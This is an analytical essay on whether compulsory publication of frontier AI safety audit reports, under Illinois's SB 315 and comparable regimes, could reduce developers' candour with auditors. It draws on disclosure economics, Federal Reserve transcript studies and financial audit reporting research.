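# Does publishing safety audit findings make AI developers less candid with auditors?

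## What frontier AI audits are and what must be published

A frontier AI audit is an independent examination of whether a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) meets a stated safety standard. The auditor uses non-public information, such as test results, internal policies and records of who approved a release. Financial auditors have long examined company accounts in a similar way, but AI safety audits are new, and developers arranged the early outside reviews voluntarily. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to make audits compulsory for the largest developers. From 2028 each of these companies must hire an auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with some passages removed.

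Publication lets customers, researchers and legislators read what the auditor concluded. But much of what an auditor learns comes from people inside the company, who may say less if they expect the result to become public. How much information could be lost depends on what an auditor needs from a company and exactly what the law makes public.

### Safety frameworks and their auditors

Most of the standard that an auditor applies comes from the developer's own safety framework, its written policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten topics that a framework must cover. They include the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the safeguards that apply when a model crosses one, the protection of unreleased model weights (a model's numerical parameters),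 the response to serious incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

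The developer chooses what its framework says on those topics, so a company with a modest framework can pass an audit that a company with an ambitious one would fail. A clean result is evidence that the developer followed its framework, which is narrower than evidence that its models are safe.

Suppose a framework commits the developer to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model above a certain score until safeguards are working. The auditor would want to know when the tests took place, what the results were, who decided to release the model, and whether the safeguards were running at release. Testing the model itself is a different job, usually done by technical evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assurance needs both evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls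 and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but it seems right.

Most of the evidence is in documents, such as test reports, meeting minutes, risk assessments and earlier versions of the framework. Some is in systems, such as logs showing who had access to model weights. The rest is what staff remember, which an auditor can learn only by talking to them. For example, an engineer may know that the team reran a dangerous-capability test because the first score was too high, while the final test report may contain only the second score.

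That example shows why auditors distinguish two kinds of information. Compelled information is what a company must hand over on request, under a law or contract that penalises refusal. Volunteered information is what a company or employee tells the auditor without a specific request. Auditors need both. Volunteered remarks point them to things worth requesting, which matters because the field is too young for anyone to have a complete list of questions. The power to compel documents lets auditors check whether those remarks were accurate and complete, so that the company does not choose all the evidence used to examine it. Candour includes answering honestly, but it also means telling auditors relevant facts they did not ask for and might not have found.

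### How much can become public

An auditor's output is a set of findings. A finding is a written conclusion that the developer did or did not meet a requirement, with the reasons. What reaches the public can range from none of this to all of it:

- **Nothing.** The report goes to the company's managers or board and stays there.
- **An acknowledgement.** The company states that an audit took place and perhaps names the auditor, without giving the result.
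- **A summary.** Readers get the main conclusions in condensed form, often in the company's own words.
- **A redacted report.** Readers get the auditor's text, minus passages that the company removed on stated grounds such as trade secrets or security.
- **The full report.**

The step from a company-written summary to a redacted report is probably the largest, because the auditor then controls the wording. A company can describe a serious lapse mildly in the summary, but it cannot rewrite the auditor's description of it in a redacted report, and can delete that description only on permitted grounds.

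Disclosure to government is separate from publication. A rule could give a regulator the full report and the public nothing, or it could give both the same redacted copy. A company deciding how much to tell an auditor may worry more about what the regulator will read than about what the public will.

### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Act requires audits of "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published reports could appear well after January 2028.

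Law firms differ slightly in how they describe what the Act requires the auditor to check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. The statute limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Section 10 requires companies to write, publish and follow a framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in Section 15, so the Act does not require the auditor to check whether the company reported them, although the auditor would look at whether the company followed its own framework's procedures for incidents.

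The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act does not define. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that there will be few candidates at first, because traditional auditors may lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience.

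#### What the auditor can see

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols. The Act specifically allows it to limit note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of materials, to require that documents be read on its premises, and to impose a duty of confidentiality. An auditor under all of these restrictions could be left with few notes or copies of the many documents it read, which would make it harder to notice that two of them conflict.

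The access clause covers materials and does not mention interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that the reference to accepted auditing standards implies interviews, since questioning staff is routine in financial audits. But a developer that preferred to answer only in writing would have some room to resist.

The penalties have a similar gap. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only for listed violations: failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, failing to have the audit done, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. Withholding something from the auditor is not on the list. The ban on false statements is not limited to public ones, so it would plausibly cover a lie to the auditor,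 and the Attorney General might argue that an audit done with key documents withheld is not the audit the Act requires. Neither argument clearly covers an employee who knows about a problem and waits to be asked. The Act therefore compels companies to provide documents, though how strongly is somewhat uncertain, and relies on the goodwill and self-interest of companies and their staff for volunteered information.

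#### What the report must contain

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. If there were material deviations, the auditor must explain each one and its rationale, and give any recommendations for improvement. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The report must also cover the people involved in the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them, the methodology, and the nature of the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

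The line about the nature of the information reviewed matters for candour because it is the only place where an outside reader might learn whether the auditor spoke to staff or only read what the company supplied.

Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to post a summary of the main findings on its website, along with a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Act doesn't govern drafts, so a developer could presumably see a draft and dispute its wording before the 30 days begin. Desai writes that the real test of any audit comes when a developer would rather not hear a finding and presses the assessor to soften it or narrow the scope.

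#### What the developer may remove

The developer makes the redactions, which must be necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the concern behind it allows. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

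Embarrassment, the risk of a lawsuit and commercial confidentiality are not in themselves grounds for redaction. The clause on security protocols protects "trade secrets and confidential business information", while the redaction clause mentions only trade secrets. A developer may therefore stop its auditor from copying a confidential document that is not a trade secret, but still have no clear ground for deleting a finding based on it. It is hard to say how strictly anyone will enforce that difference, because those responsible for enforcing it see only the redacted copy.

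#### Whether officials can demand the rest

The Attorney General and the Agency cannot use the Act's audit provisions to obtain an unredacted copy of the report. They may request access to it, but the same redactions apply. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

The drafting history supports this reading. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed one version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), on 11 May and a second, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), on 19 May. The audit rules changed substantially between the two versions, and the Act uses the later wording.

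| Provision | Draft of 11 May | Draft of 19 May and final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the audit duty | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Lapses the report must describe | Any identified noncompliance | Material deviations, with their rationale |
| What officials get on request | The report, minus only what federal law requires the developer to remove | The report, minus everything the developer may remove from the public version |
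| Publication deadline | None | 30 days after receipt |
| Public summary | Not required | Required |
| Limits on the auditor's notes and copies | Not mentioned | Allowed |

The redraft gave the public a firmer right to a less detailed document and removed officials' access to a fuller one. The change from "any" noncompliance to "material" deviations probably makes employees a little more candid, since they can mention a small slip to the auditor without its having to appear in the report. Removing officials' access may also help, but it means no public authority can routinely check whether a redaction was justified.

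An unredacted report could also reach the state in other ways. If the Attorney General sued a developer, ordinary court procedure might well require the developer to hand over the copy it has to keep, and the Act leaves duties under other laws unchanged. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain such documents, because they exempted any unredacted audit reports, and any auditors' notes and working papers, in officials' possession from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The exemption prevents members of the public from requesting the documents, but it does not keep them out of court, as a privilege would, or bar officials who know their contents from using them for punishment, as a use restriction would.

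### Rules that settle less

Illinois is unusual in requiring both an audit and its publication. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord that will produce audits sooner, but with far fewer rules. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

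The accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them. The long extracts in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) do not require companies to publish the auditor's report, a summary of it, or even the fact that an audit took place. The extracts include the hope that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but on that text the public would have to base its confidence on knowing that the arrangement exists.

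On 3 December the White House announced deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline to finish. Their role has also become a little less clear. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working, while the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes an internal team and an external auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which could mean something closer to continuous evaluation. Desai objects that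 the accord doesn't define who may conduct the assessments or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports. Neither law requires an audit, but the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins treats this as a policy commitment that the developer defines. Under these laws, readers may learn little more than that outsiders took part in testing a model.

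Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the regulator sees much more than the public does, whereas in Illinois both see the same thing. The July 2025 code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, largely unredacted access to their safety frameworks and to a report on each model. In many cases they must also have independent evaluators test the model. They publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

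Federal legislation could still change these requirements. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Illinois lets a developer comply with designated federal rules instead of the state's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that, unlike the comparable provisions in California and New York, this option applies only if the federal rules also require third-party audits. The federal audit requirements must be "substantially equivalent" to the state's or stricter, but the Illinois Act does not specify whether equivalence includes publication. If the Agency decided that it did not, a confidential federal audit could replace the published Illinois one.

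### The question

Before 2028, the same companies may go through outside audits that nobody has to publish. Some will take place under the accord, and there may be others, since Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. From 2028, the companies will go through audits whose findings appear on their websites. Auditors will be best placed to see whether companies become less candid after that change, but confidentiality terms may keep them from describing what they see.

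The question is about the effect of publication alone, at a frontier developer whose auditor already has the access that Illinois grants. Do the company and its staff volunteer less information when they know the findings will appear in a summary and a redacted report than when the findings go only to the board? If so, does the audit lose more because of problems that nobody mentions than it gains because outsiders can read the result and press the company to act on it?

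In Illinois it will be difficult to separate the effect of publication from the effect of punishment. A developer can be fined for failing to follow the framework, so a finding of material deviation may describe an offence, and the Attorney General receives it along with everyone else. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company the Act covers, so lawsuits may worry developers more. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but it leaves other grounds for suing intact. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in litigation and "roadmaps for regulators". The firm advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process well before the first audit. A developer that follows this advice may become more guarded with its auditor, and it would have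 reason to do so even if the report went only to the Attorney General.

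## How publication could change what a company tells its auditor

Lawsuits are the most obvious reason for a company to say less to an auditor whose report will become public. If an engineer mentions that a safeguard was off for two weeks after a release, and the auditor reports this as a material deviation, anyone who thinks the model harmed them in those two weeks could use the report to start building a case. A plaintiff who had already sued might get an unpublished report through the court, so publication mainly helps people find out that there is something to sue over. But a company can also be held liable for failing to disclose a risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that such liability has been an issue in litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco.

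A company's fear of regulators is harder to attribute to publication, since the Illinois Attorney General gets a copy of the report anyway. But publication also lets authorities read the report who otherwise have no right to it, such as other states' attorneys general, federal agencies and the EU's AI Office, and any of them could then open an inquiry.

A bad finding can also drive away customers, recruits and investors, and the damage may not match the seriousness of the problem, because readers see only what the auditor wrote. If one developer tells its auditor about twelve lapses, and another says nothing about its twenty but the auditor finds five of them, the first will look worse. A company that expects readers to make this mistake has a reason to keep quiet about its own lapses.

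Rivals will read the reports too, and could learn how a developer protects its model weights or tests for dangerous capabilities, although the Illinois redaction rules should let the developer remove most of that as a trade secret or a security risk. The rules don't stop a rival's sales staff from quoting an embarrassing finding to customers, which may be the bigger worry in a market with so few sellers.

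Staff also have their own reasons to hold back, separate from the company's. An engineer who tells an auditor about a rerun test may be describing a colleague's mistake or a manager's decision. Even if the report names nobody, people inside the company can probably work out who was involved and who talked. Staff may therefore stay guarded even when the company sincerely tells them to be open, and there are already signs of self-censorship among employees of AI companies. It is less clear that publication makes this much worse. The person most engineers have reason to fear is their own manager, who may see the report even if it is never published. Publication matters to the engineer mainly because it gives the manager more reason to be angry.

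### Choosing not to look

A disclosure rule can make a company less willing to look for problems, and a company cannot tell its auditor about problems it hasn't found. Polinsky and Shavell analyze this in a model of firms that do not know how much harm their products cause but can pay for tests to find out. A firm that tests must reveal the result under mandatory disclosure but can withhold it under voluntary disclosure, in which case customers cannot tell whether the firm got a bad result or never tested.

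Suppose, for example, that harm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that half the firms have tested. Firms with good results will reveal them, so customers expect a silent firm to be worse than the overall average of 5. But many silent firms simply haven't tested, so the correct estimate for a silent firm is only about 5.9. A firm with a result of 3 therefore reveals it, while a firm with a result of 9 stays silent and customers assume its harm is about 5.9.

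Voluntary disclosure gives firms a reason to test, because they can advertise a good result and hide a bad one. Not testing also hurts a firm more than it would under mandatory disclosure, because customers assume an untested firm is a 5.9, which is worse than the 5 they would otherwise assume. Mandatory disclosure removes both incentives, so fewer firms test. Polinsky and Shavell show that society can be better off under either rule, since voluntary disclosure gives customers more good results to act on but hides the bad ones. They could not find a simple description of when each rule does better, so their model gives a reason to expect the effect but no estimate of its size.

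In the model, the disclosure rule makes no difference if firms must compensate customers for all harm regardless of fault, because customers then have no reason to care about the risk. This offers little reassurance about catastrophic risks from AI, since a developer might be unable to pay for the damage and many victims would not be its customers.

Polinsky and Shavell also point out that mandatory disclosure would have no such drawback if the government could perfectly regulate what firms investigate. The Illinois system partly does this, because a developer can't skip the tests that its framework promises. But a developer worried about published findings can promise fewer tests, or vaguer ones. Outsiders could notice this by comparing the public frameworks from before and after 2028. They would find it much harder to notice that a company had stopped doing internal reviews it never promised.

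### Reasons to say more

The same made-up numbers support the opposite conclusion if everyone knows that every firm has tested. Customers first assume that a quiet firm has an average result of 5, so every firm with a safer result, below 5, reveals it. The firms that are still quiet now average 7.5, so those below 7.5 reveal their results too, and this continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain by doing so. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. The argument fails in Polinsky and Shavell's model because a quiet firm might not have tested.

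Silence is informative when the auditor knows that the information exists. If a framework requires a test for help with biological weapons, an auditor who hears nothing about the result will suspect a bad one and ask for it. Publication lets readers reason in the same way. If published reports show how each auditor gathered information, a developer whose auditor spoke to no staff may look bad next to one whose auditor interviewed fifty. Readers can't make that comparison when reports go only to the board. But the unravelling argument is weakest for volunteered information, where candour matters most. If an engineer knows that a test was rerun and doesn't mention it, an auditor who is unaware of the rerun can't tell that the engineer is withholding anything.

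Publication also gives companies a reason to fix problems before the auditor arrives. The auditor then hears about fewer problems, which could look like a loss of candour even though the company is safer. Companies can fix only some problems in time. A company can tighten access to its model weights in the month before an audit, but it cannot undo a release that skipped a required test, and the auditor would still have to report the skipped test if it was a material deviation.

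Publication may also change how auditors behave. An auditor who signs a clean public report risks embarrassment if a serious problem comes out later, so they have a reason to look harder. But they also want the client to hire them again, which is a reason to word findings gently, and the client will care more about the wording if the public can read it. It is hard to guess which incentive will matter more in a new profession with very few clients.

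### A small model

A small model illustrates how some of these pressures combine, though its numbers do not come from data. In it, a company knows about a problem before an audit. If it tells the auditor, it pays r to fix the problem. With probability q the finding also becomes public, which costs a further L through effects such as lawsuits and lost customers. The expected cost of telling the auditor is r + qL.

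If the company says nothing, the auditor finds the problem unaided with probability p. The company then pays everything it would have paid for telling, plus an extra penalty K for having hidden the problem. If the auditor misses it, the company pays nothing. The expected cost of hiding is p(r + qL + K), so telling is at least as cheap when

K ≥ (1 − p)(r + qL) / p

Let the repair cost 2 and the publicity cost 10.

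| Auditor's chance of finding the problem unaided | Smallest penalty that makes telling worthwhile, private report | Same, published report |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 3 | 18 |
| 80 percent | 0.5 | 3 |

With the weaker auditor, publication raises the necessary penalty from 3 to 18. With the stronger auditor, the necessary penalty is only 3 even under full publication, so better detection can completely offset the effect of publication. But this requires the auditor to find twice as many problems without help, and auditors rely on volunteered information partly because they can't do that. Raising the penalty instead may be difficult in Illinois, where withholding information from the auditor is not among the listed violations.

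Publication could itself increase the penalty for concealment, because a public statement that a company misled its auditor may do more damage than one about the original problem. Let M be the extra harm from publicity about the concealment. Publication then makes telling the auditor more attractive overall if M is larger than L(1 − p)/p. M must be above 15 with the weaker auditor, which is one and a half times the harm from publicity about the problem itself, but only above 2.5 with the stronger one.

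The results also change if the company can fix the problem before the audit. With the weaker auditor and a penalty for hiding of only 1, a company whose report stays private loses 1.2 on average by hiding the problem and 2 by fixing it, so it leaves the problem alone. If the report becomes public, the company loses 5.2 by hiding the problem, 12 by telling the auditor and still only 2 by fixing it early, so it fixes the problem. The auditor hears nothing in either case, but the problem is fixed only when the report is public. This is a reason not to treat candour as the only measure of an audit's success.

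The model leaves out several considerations. One is that an unfixed problem might cause an accident, which would give the company a reason to speak up apart from the audit. The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker, so it excludes engineers' separate worries, and it assumes the company already knows about the problem, so it excludes the temptation to avoid looking. It assumes publicity does the same harm however the problem came to light, although readers might be kinder to a company that reported and fixed it. Finally, it holds p fixed, but in practice one volunteered remark can lead an auditor to several other problems, and a company might value that help or fear it.

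### Speech before and after publication at the Federal Reserve

The best measurement of how people speak before and after publication comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven Federal Reserve Governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no tape or transcript was kept once the minutes were done. In October 1993 most of them learned that staff had kept typed transcripts all along.

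The transcripts came to light because Representative Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* also cites suspected leaks to the press. The FOMC soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, its Chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers therefore have verbatim records of many of the same people speaking both when they thought the public would never read their words and when they knew it would.

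Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to study the effect of this change on dissent. They looked at whether members disagreed aloud with Chairman Greenspan's proposals in 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. Spoken disagreement is more informative than votes, which are nearly unanimous. Meade (2005), who compiled the data, found that voting members voiced disagreement about the interest rate 11.8 percent of the time and non-voting members 19.3 percent. Meade and Stasavage found that members became less willing to disagree once they knew about the transcripts, and in an earlier version of the study reported this for views on both current interest rates and the likely direction of future policy.

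Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what members said as well as whether they dissented. They followed the 19 people who were members in late 1993 for up to four years before and after the change. In the part of the meeting where members debate policy, the average member spoke 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer separate statements. Members also asked 29 percent fewer questions and cited 45 percent more numbers. They seem to have begun arriving with prepared speeches and arguing with each other less.

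Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. The economy changed over those years, and monetary economics may have become more technical everywhere. Staff also lightly edited the transcripts from the 1994 meetings onward, according to the FOMC's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*. They may have removed short interjections that the researchers would otherwise have counted.

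To get around this, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers have more of their reputation still to build. Newcomers cut their statements and questions more than colleagues with 20 more years of experience did. The extra cut was 34 percent of the average before the change for statements and 52 percent for questions. Newcomers also became somewhat less likely to dissent, judging by the topics they discussed.

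But newcomers also began to prepare more. In the earlier part of the meeting, where members describe the state of the economy, the amount of data they cited and the range of topics they covered rose relative to those of veterans. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics that newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That may be right, although a member's influence is only a rough sign of how informative their remarks were.

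The evidence on dissent is less solid than the evidence on how members talked. Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in dissent for the committee as a whole. When they used Meade and Stasavage's coding of dissent, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not significant either. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied many more meetings, 347 from 1970 to 2008, and did find a drop. They estimate that disagreement with the Chair fell by about 10 percentage points from 29 percent among Governors, and by about 4 points among the regional presidents.

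In the same study, Iaryczower and colleagues built a statistical model of how members form their recommendations to estimate how often those recommendations were right. They estimated that publication made members more accurate overall, although less accurate in booms and more accurate in recessions. The main reason was that members who wanted to appear competent and unbiased held back their usual leanings towards higher or lower rates. If so, some of the disagreement that disappeared came from bias, and the committee lost less information than the drop suggests. The estimate depends on strong assumptions, such as that some members are experts who always know the true state of the economy, so it deserves less weight than the counts of questions and statements.

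Some of the disagreement may have moved into private discussions. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, argue that experts who must debate in public will settle their differences privately first, as Greenspan had predicted. Laurence Meyer, a former Governor, said that Greenspan visited Governors one by one before meetings and later sounded them out at a Board meeting the day before. Meyer joined after 1993, so his account shows that private discussions took place, but not that publication caused them.

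Calomiris (2020) argues that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and points out that Governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. A dominant Chairman could also explain why Governors rarely dissented. Private discussions probably don't explain all of the change in how members spoke, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left out the Governors, who work in the same buildings as the Chairman.

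Publication could discourage candor less in an AI audit than at the FOMC, because the FOMC transcripts attach every sentence to a named person, whereas an audit report gives the auditor's conclusions about a company. Two other differences could make the effect stronger. The transcripts appear after five years and an Illinois report appears within 30 days, and an employee who admits to a safety lapse probably has more to lose than an FOMC member giving an opinion about the economy. The result that seems most likely to carry over is that newer people go quiet first, which is worrying because junior staff often run the tests.

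Hansen and colleagues suggest publishing the prepared part of a discussion but keeping the spontaneous part confidential. They cite the Bank of England, which agreed to publish transcripts of the second day of its policy meetings, when members read prepared statements, but not of the first day, when they debated freely. Illinois has ended up with a similar arrangement, because the auditor's report becomes public but the auditor's conversations with staff do not.

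### Withheld information leaves no record

Researchers could study the FOMC in this way only because staff had kept a record that members didn't know about. Swank and colleagues observe that theories about open and closed decision-making are normally hard to test because what people say in closed meetings stays hidden. Audits are even harder to study, because researchers would need to detect what people didn't tell the auditor.

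Counting findings does not show whether publication made a company less candid. Suppose an auditor reports twelve deviations in a private audit and seven in a published one the following year. The company may have fixed five problems, staff may have stopped mentioning five, or the auditor may have decided that five were not material. An increase would be just as ambiguous, since the auditor could have been more careful, the company more open or its practices less safe.

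Problems that surface later are better evidence, because after an incident, a lawsuit or a whistleblower's complaint, investigators can sometimes establish what the company knew at the time of the audit and whether it told the auditor. But this evidence covers only the problems that surfaced, and it may take years to emerge. Experiments avoid these limits because the researcher knows what each participant could have disclosed. Accounting researchers have run one with managers, though participants in an experiment have much less at stake than a company facing a lawsuit.

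Auditors could collect more useful data with little extra work by noting whether each finding began with a document they had requested or with something an employee volunteered. If the volunteered share fell sharply after publication began, and the auditor's methods had stayed the same, that would be fairly strong evidence of lost candour. This method would still miss anything that staff never mentioned with or without publication, and it would need a baseline from the private audits that take place before 2028.

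## Financial audit reports that disclose more

For about seventy years, auditors of US companies published almost the same short letter about every set of accounts. It explained what an audit is and gave an opinion on whether the accounts fairly presented the company's finances, so anyone who knew the opinion was clean had little reason to read the rest. Since 2019, auditors of large US listed companies have also had to describe the hardest parts of each audit in their own words, and auditors in the UK, the EU and elsewhere work under similar rules. Critics of the US rule warned that it would make managers and directors less open with auditors. Researchers and the regulator have both looked for that effect, and their results seem at first to conflict.

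### From a verdict to an explanation

The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets standards for audits of US listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. It began consulting on the audit report in 2010, when many investors complained that the report contained little or nothing specific to the company. Some thought that fuller reports would have helped before and during the 2008 financial crisis. After three rounds of public comment, the PCAOB published the new rule in *The Auditor's Report on an Audit of Financial Statements* (2017).

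The rule keeps the pass-or-fail opinion and adds a section on critical audit matters. A critical audit matter is something the auditor reported, or was required to report, to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the auditor. The matter must relate to material accounts or disclosures and have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". The auditor explains why the matter qualified and how the audit dealt with it.

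Suppose a company paid $5 billion for a rival whose identifiable assets were worth $3 billion. The company records the other $2 billion as goodwill, and must write it down if the rival's business turns out to be worth less than expected. Whether a write-down is due depends on sales forecasts that nobody can check in advance. The auditor might therefore report goodwill as a critical audit matter, explaining that the forecasts took a lot of judgment to assess and that valuation specialists helped test them.

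The company in this example passed its audit. A critical audit matter means that an area was hard to audit, not that the company got it wrong. An Illinois AI auditor, by contrast, has to report each material deviation, so managers have less to fear from the financial rule. If the financial rule had clearly made them less candid, that would have been a bad sign for AI audits, but finding no effect is only mildly reassuring.

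Outside the US, the equivalent disclosures are usually called key audit matters. France introduced a version in 2003 (Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms, 2023, *Old Institutions, New Report*). The UK adopted a rule for accounting periods that began in or after October 2012 (Gold and Heilmann, 2019, *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)*). An EU regulation followed in June 2016, and an international standard that December. The US rule took effect for large companies in June 2019 and for most others in December 2020. The rules differ in detail but are similar enough that evidence from one country is of some use in another.

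### The warning about candour

Companies and audit committee members who commented on the US proposal generally opposed requiring auditors to report critical audit matters. Some commenters argued that auditors, managers and directors would speak less freely out of worry about what the auditor might publish. At least one said managers might hide an issue from the auditor to keep it out of the report. Others thought the rule would improve communication.

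The PCAOB thought managers were unlikely to withhold information about the most critical issues, because an auditor who can't get necessary information may be unable to give a clean opinion. It suggested that managers might even tell the auditor more, to show that an issue was simpler than it looked and did not belong in the report. It also noted that auditors already have to raise most of these subjects with the audit committee, so the rule could discourage only the few communications that no standard requires.

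That last argument is weaker than it looks, because it concerns what auditors tell directors, and auditors can pass on only what managers have told them or what the audit has found. Volunteered information also comes from conversations that no rule requires. These conversations may be a small part of a financial audit, since accountants have had a long time to work out what to ask for, but they will probably be a larger part of an AI audit.

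### Experiments with managers, directors and auditors

Cade and Hodge (2014) tested the warning directly in *The Effect of Expanding the Audit Report on Managers’ Communication Openness*. Participants decided how much of their private information about their accounting choices to share with their auditor. Cade and Hodge varied whether the auditor would later have to publish details of the accounting estimates, details of the audit procedures, or neither.

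Participants shared less when the auditor had to discuss their key estimates in public. A report that described only the audit procedures did not have the same effect, particularly when participants trusted their auditors. Because estimates reflect the manager's own judgment and procedures are the auditor's work, managers seem to have been guarding against exposure of their own choices rather than against publication in general. If AI developers behave the same way, an AI auditor could describe its methods without making developers much less candid, but explaining why a developer released a model before finishing its tests would reduce candour more.

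The researchers could observe people withholding information, but participants who keep quiet in an experiment do not risk losing a clean opinion or damaging a relationship with an auditor that may last for years. The PCAOB noted that in experiments on audit reports generally, new information may stand out more to participants than it would in a real market. The study was still a working paper when Gold and Heilmann reviewed it in 2019. It is good evidence that the incentive to withhold exists, but it does not reliably show how much a real company would withhold.

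Yoon Ju Kang ran a similar experiment with directors, which the PCAOB described when it adopted the rule. The participants, most of them experienced audit committee members, asked fewer probing questions when they knew that the auditor's report would discuss a significant accounting estimate. Kang thought they were subconsciously protecting themselves from later challenges by investors. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee also asked fewer questions once they knew that transcripts would be published, although in that case the public would read the members' own words. The PCAOB replied to Kang's finding that it knew of no evidence of such an effect in countries that had already adopted fuller reports, and that an experiment can hardly recreate a real director's legal responsibility.

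Some experiments found benefits. In one by Klueber and colleagues, described by Gold and Heilmann, managers did less earnings management (adjusting the accounts to make profits look better) when they expected the auditor to publish details specific to their company. Fuller (2015) ran an experiment with serving finance executives in *The Effect of Auditor Reporting Choice and Audit Committee Oversight Strength*. According to the PCAOB, the executives disclosed the most in their own accounts when they expected a detailed description from the auditor and the audit committee was strong.

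Fuller's result is compatible with that of Cade and Hodge, because the public could learn more about an estimate even if the auditor learns less. A manager who expects the auditor to write about an estimate has a reason to publish a careful explanation first, and also a reason to give the auditor less material.

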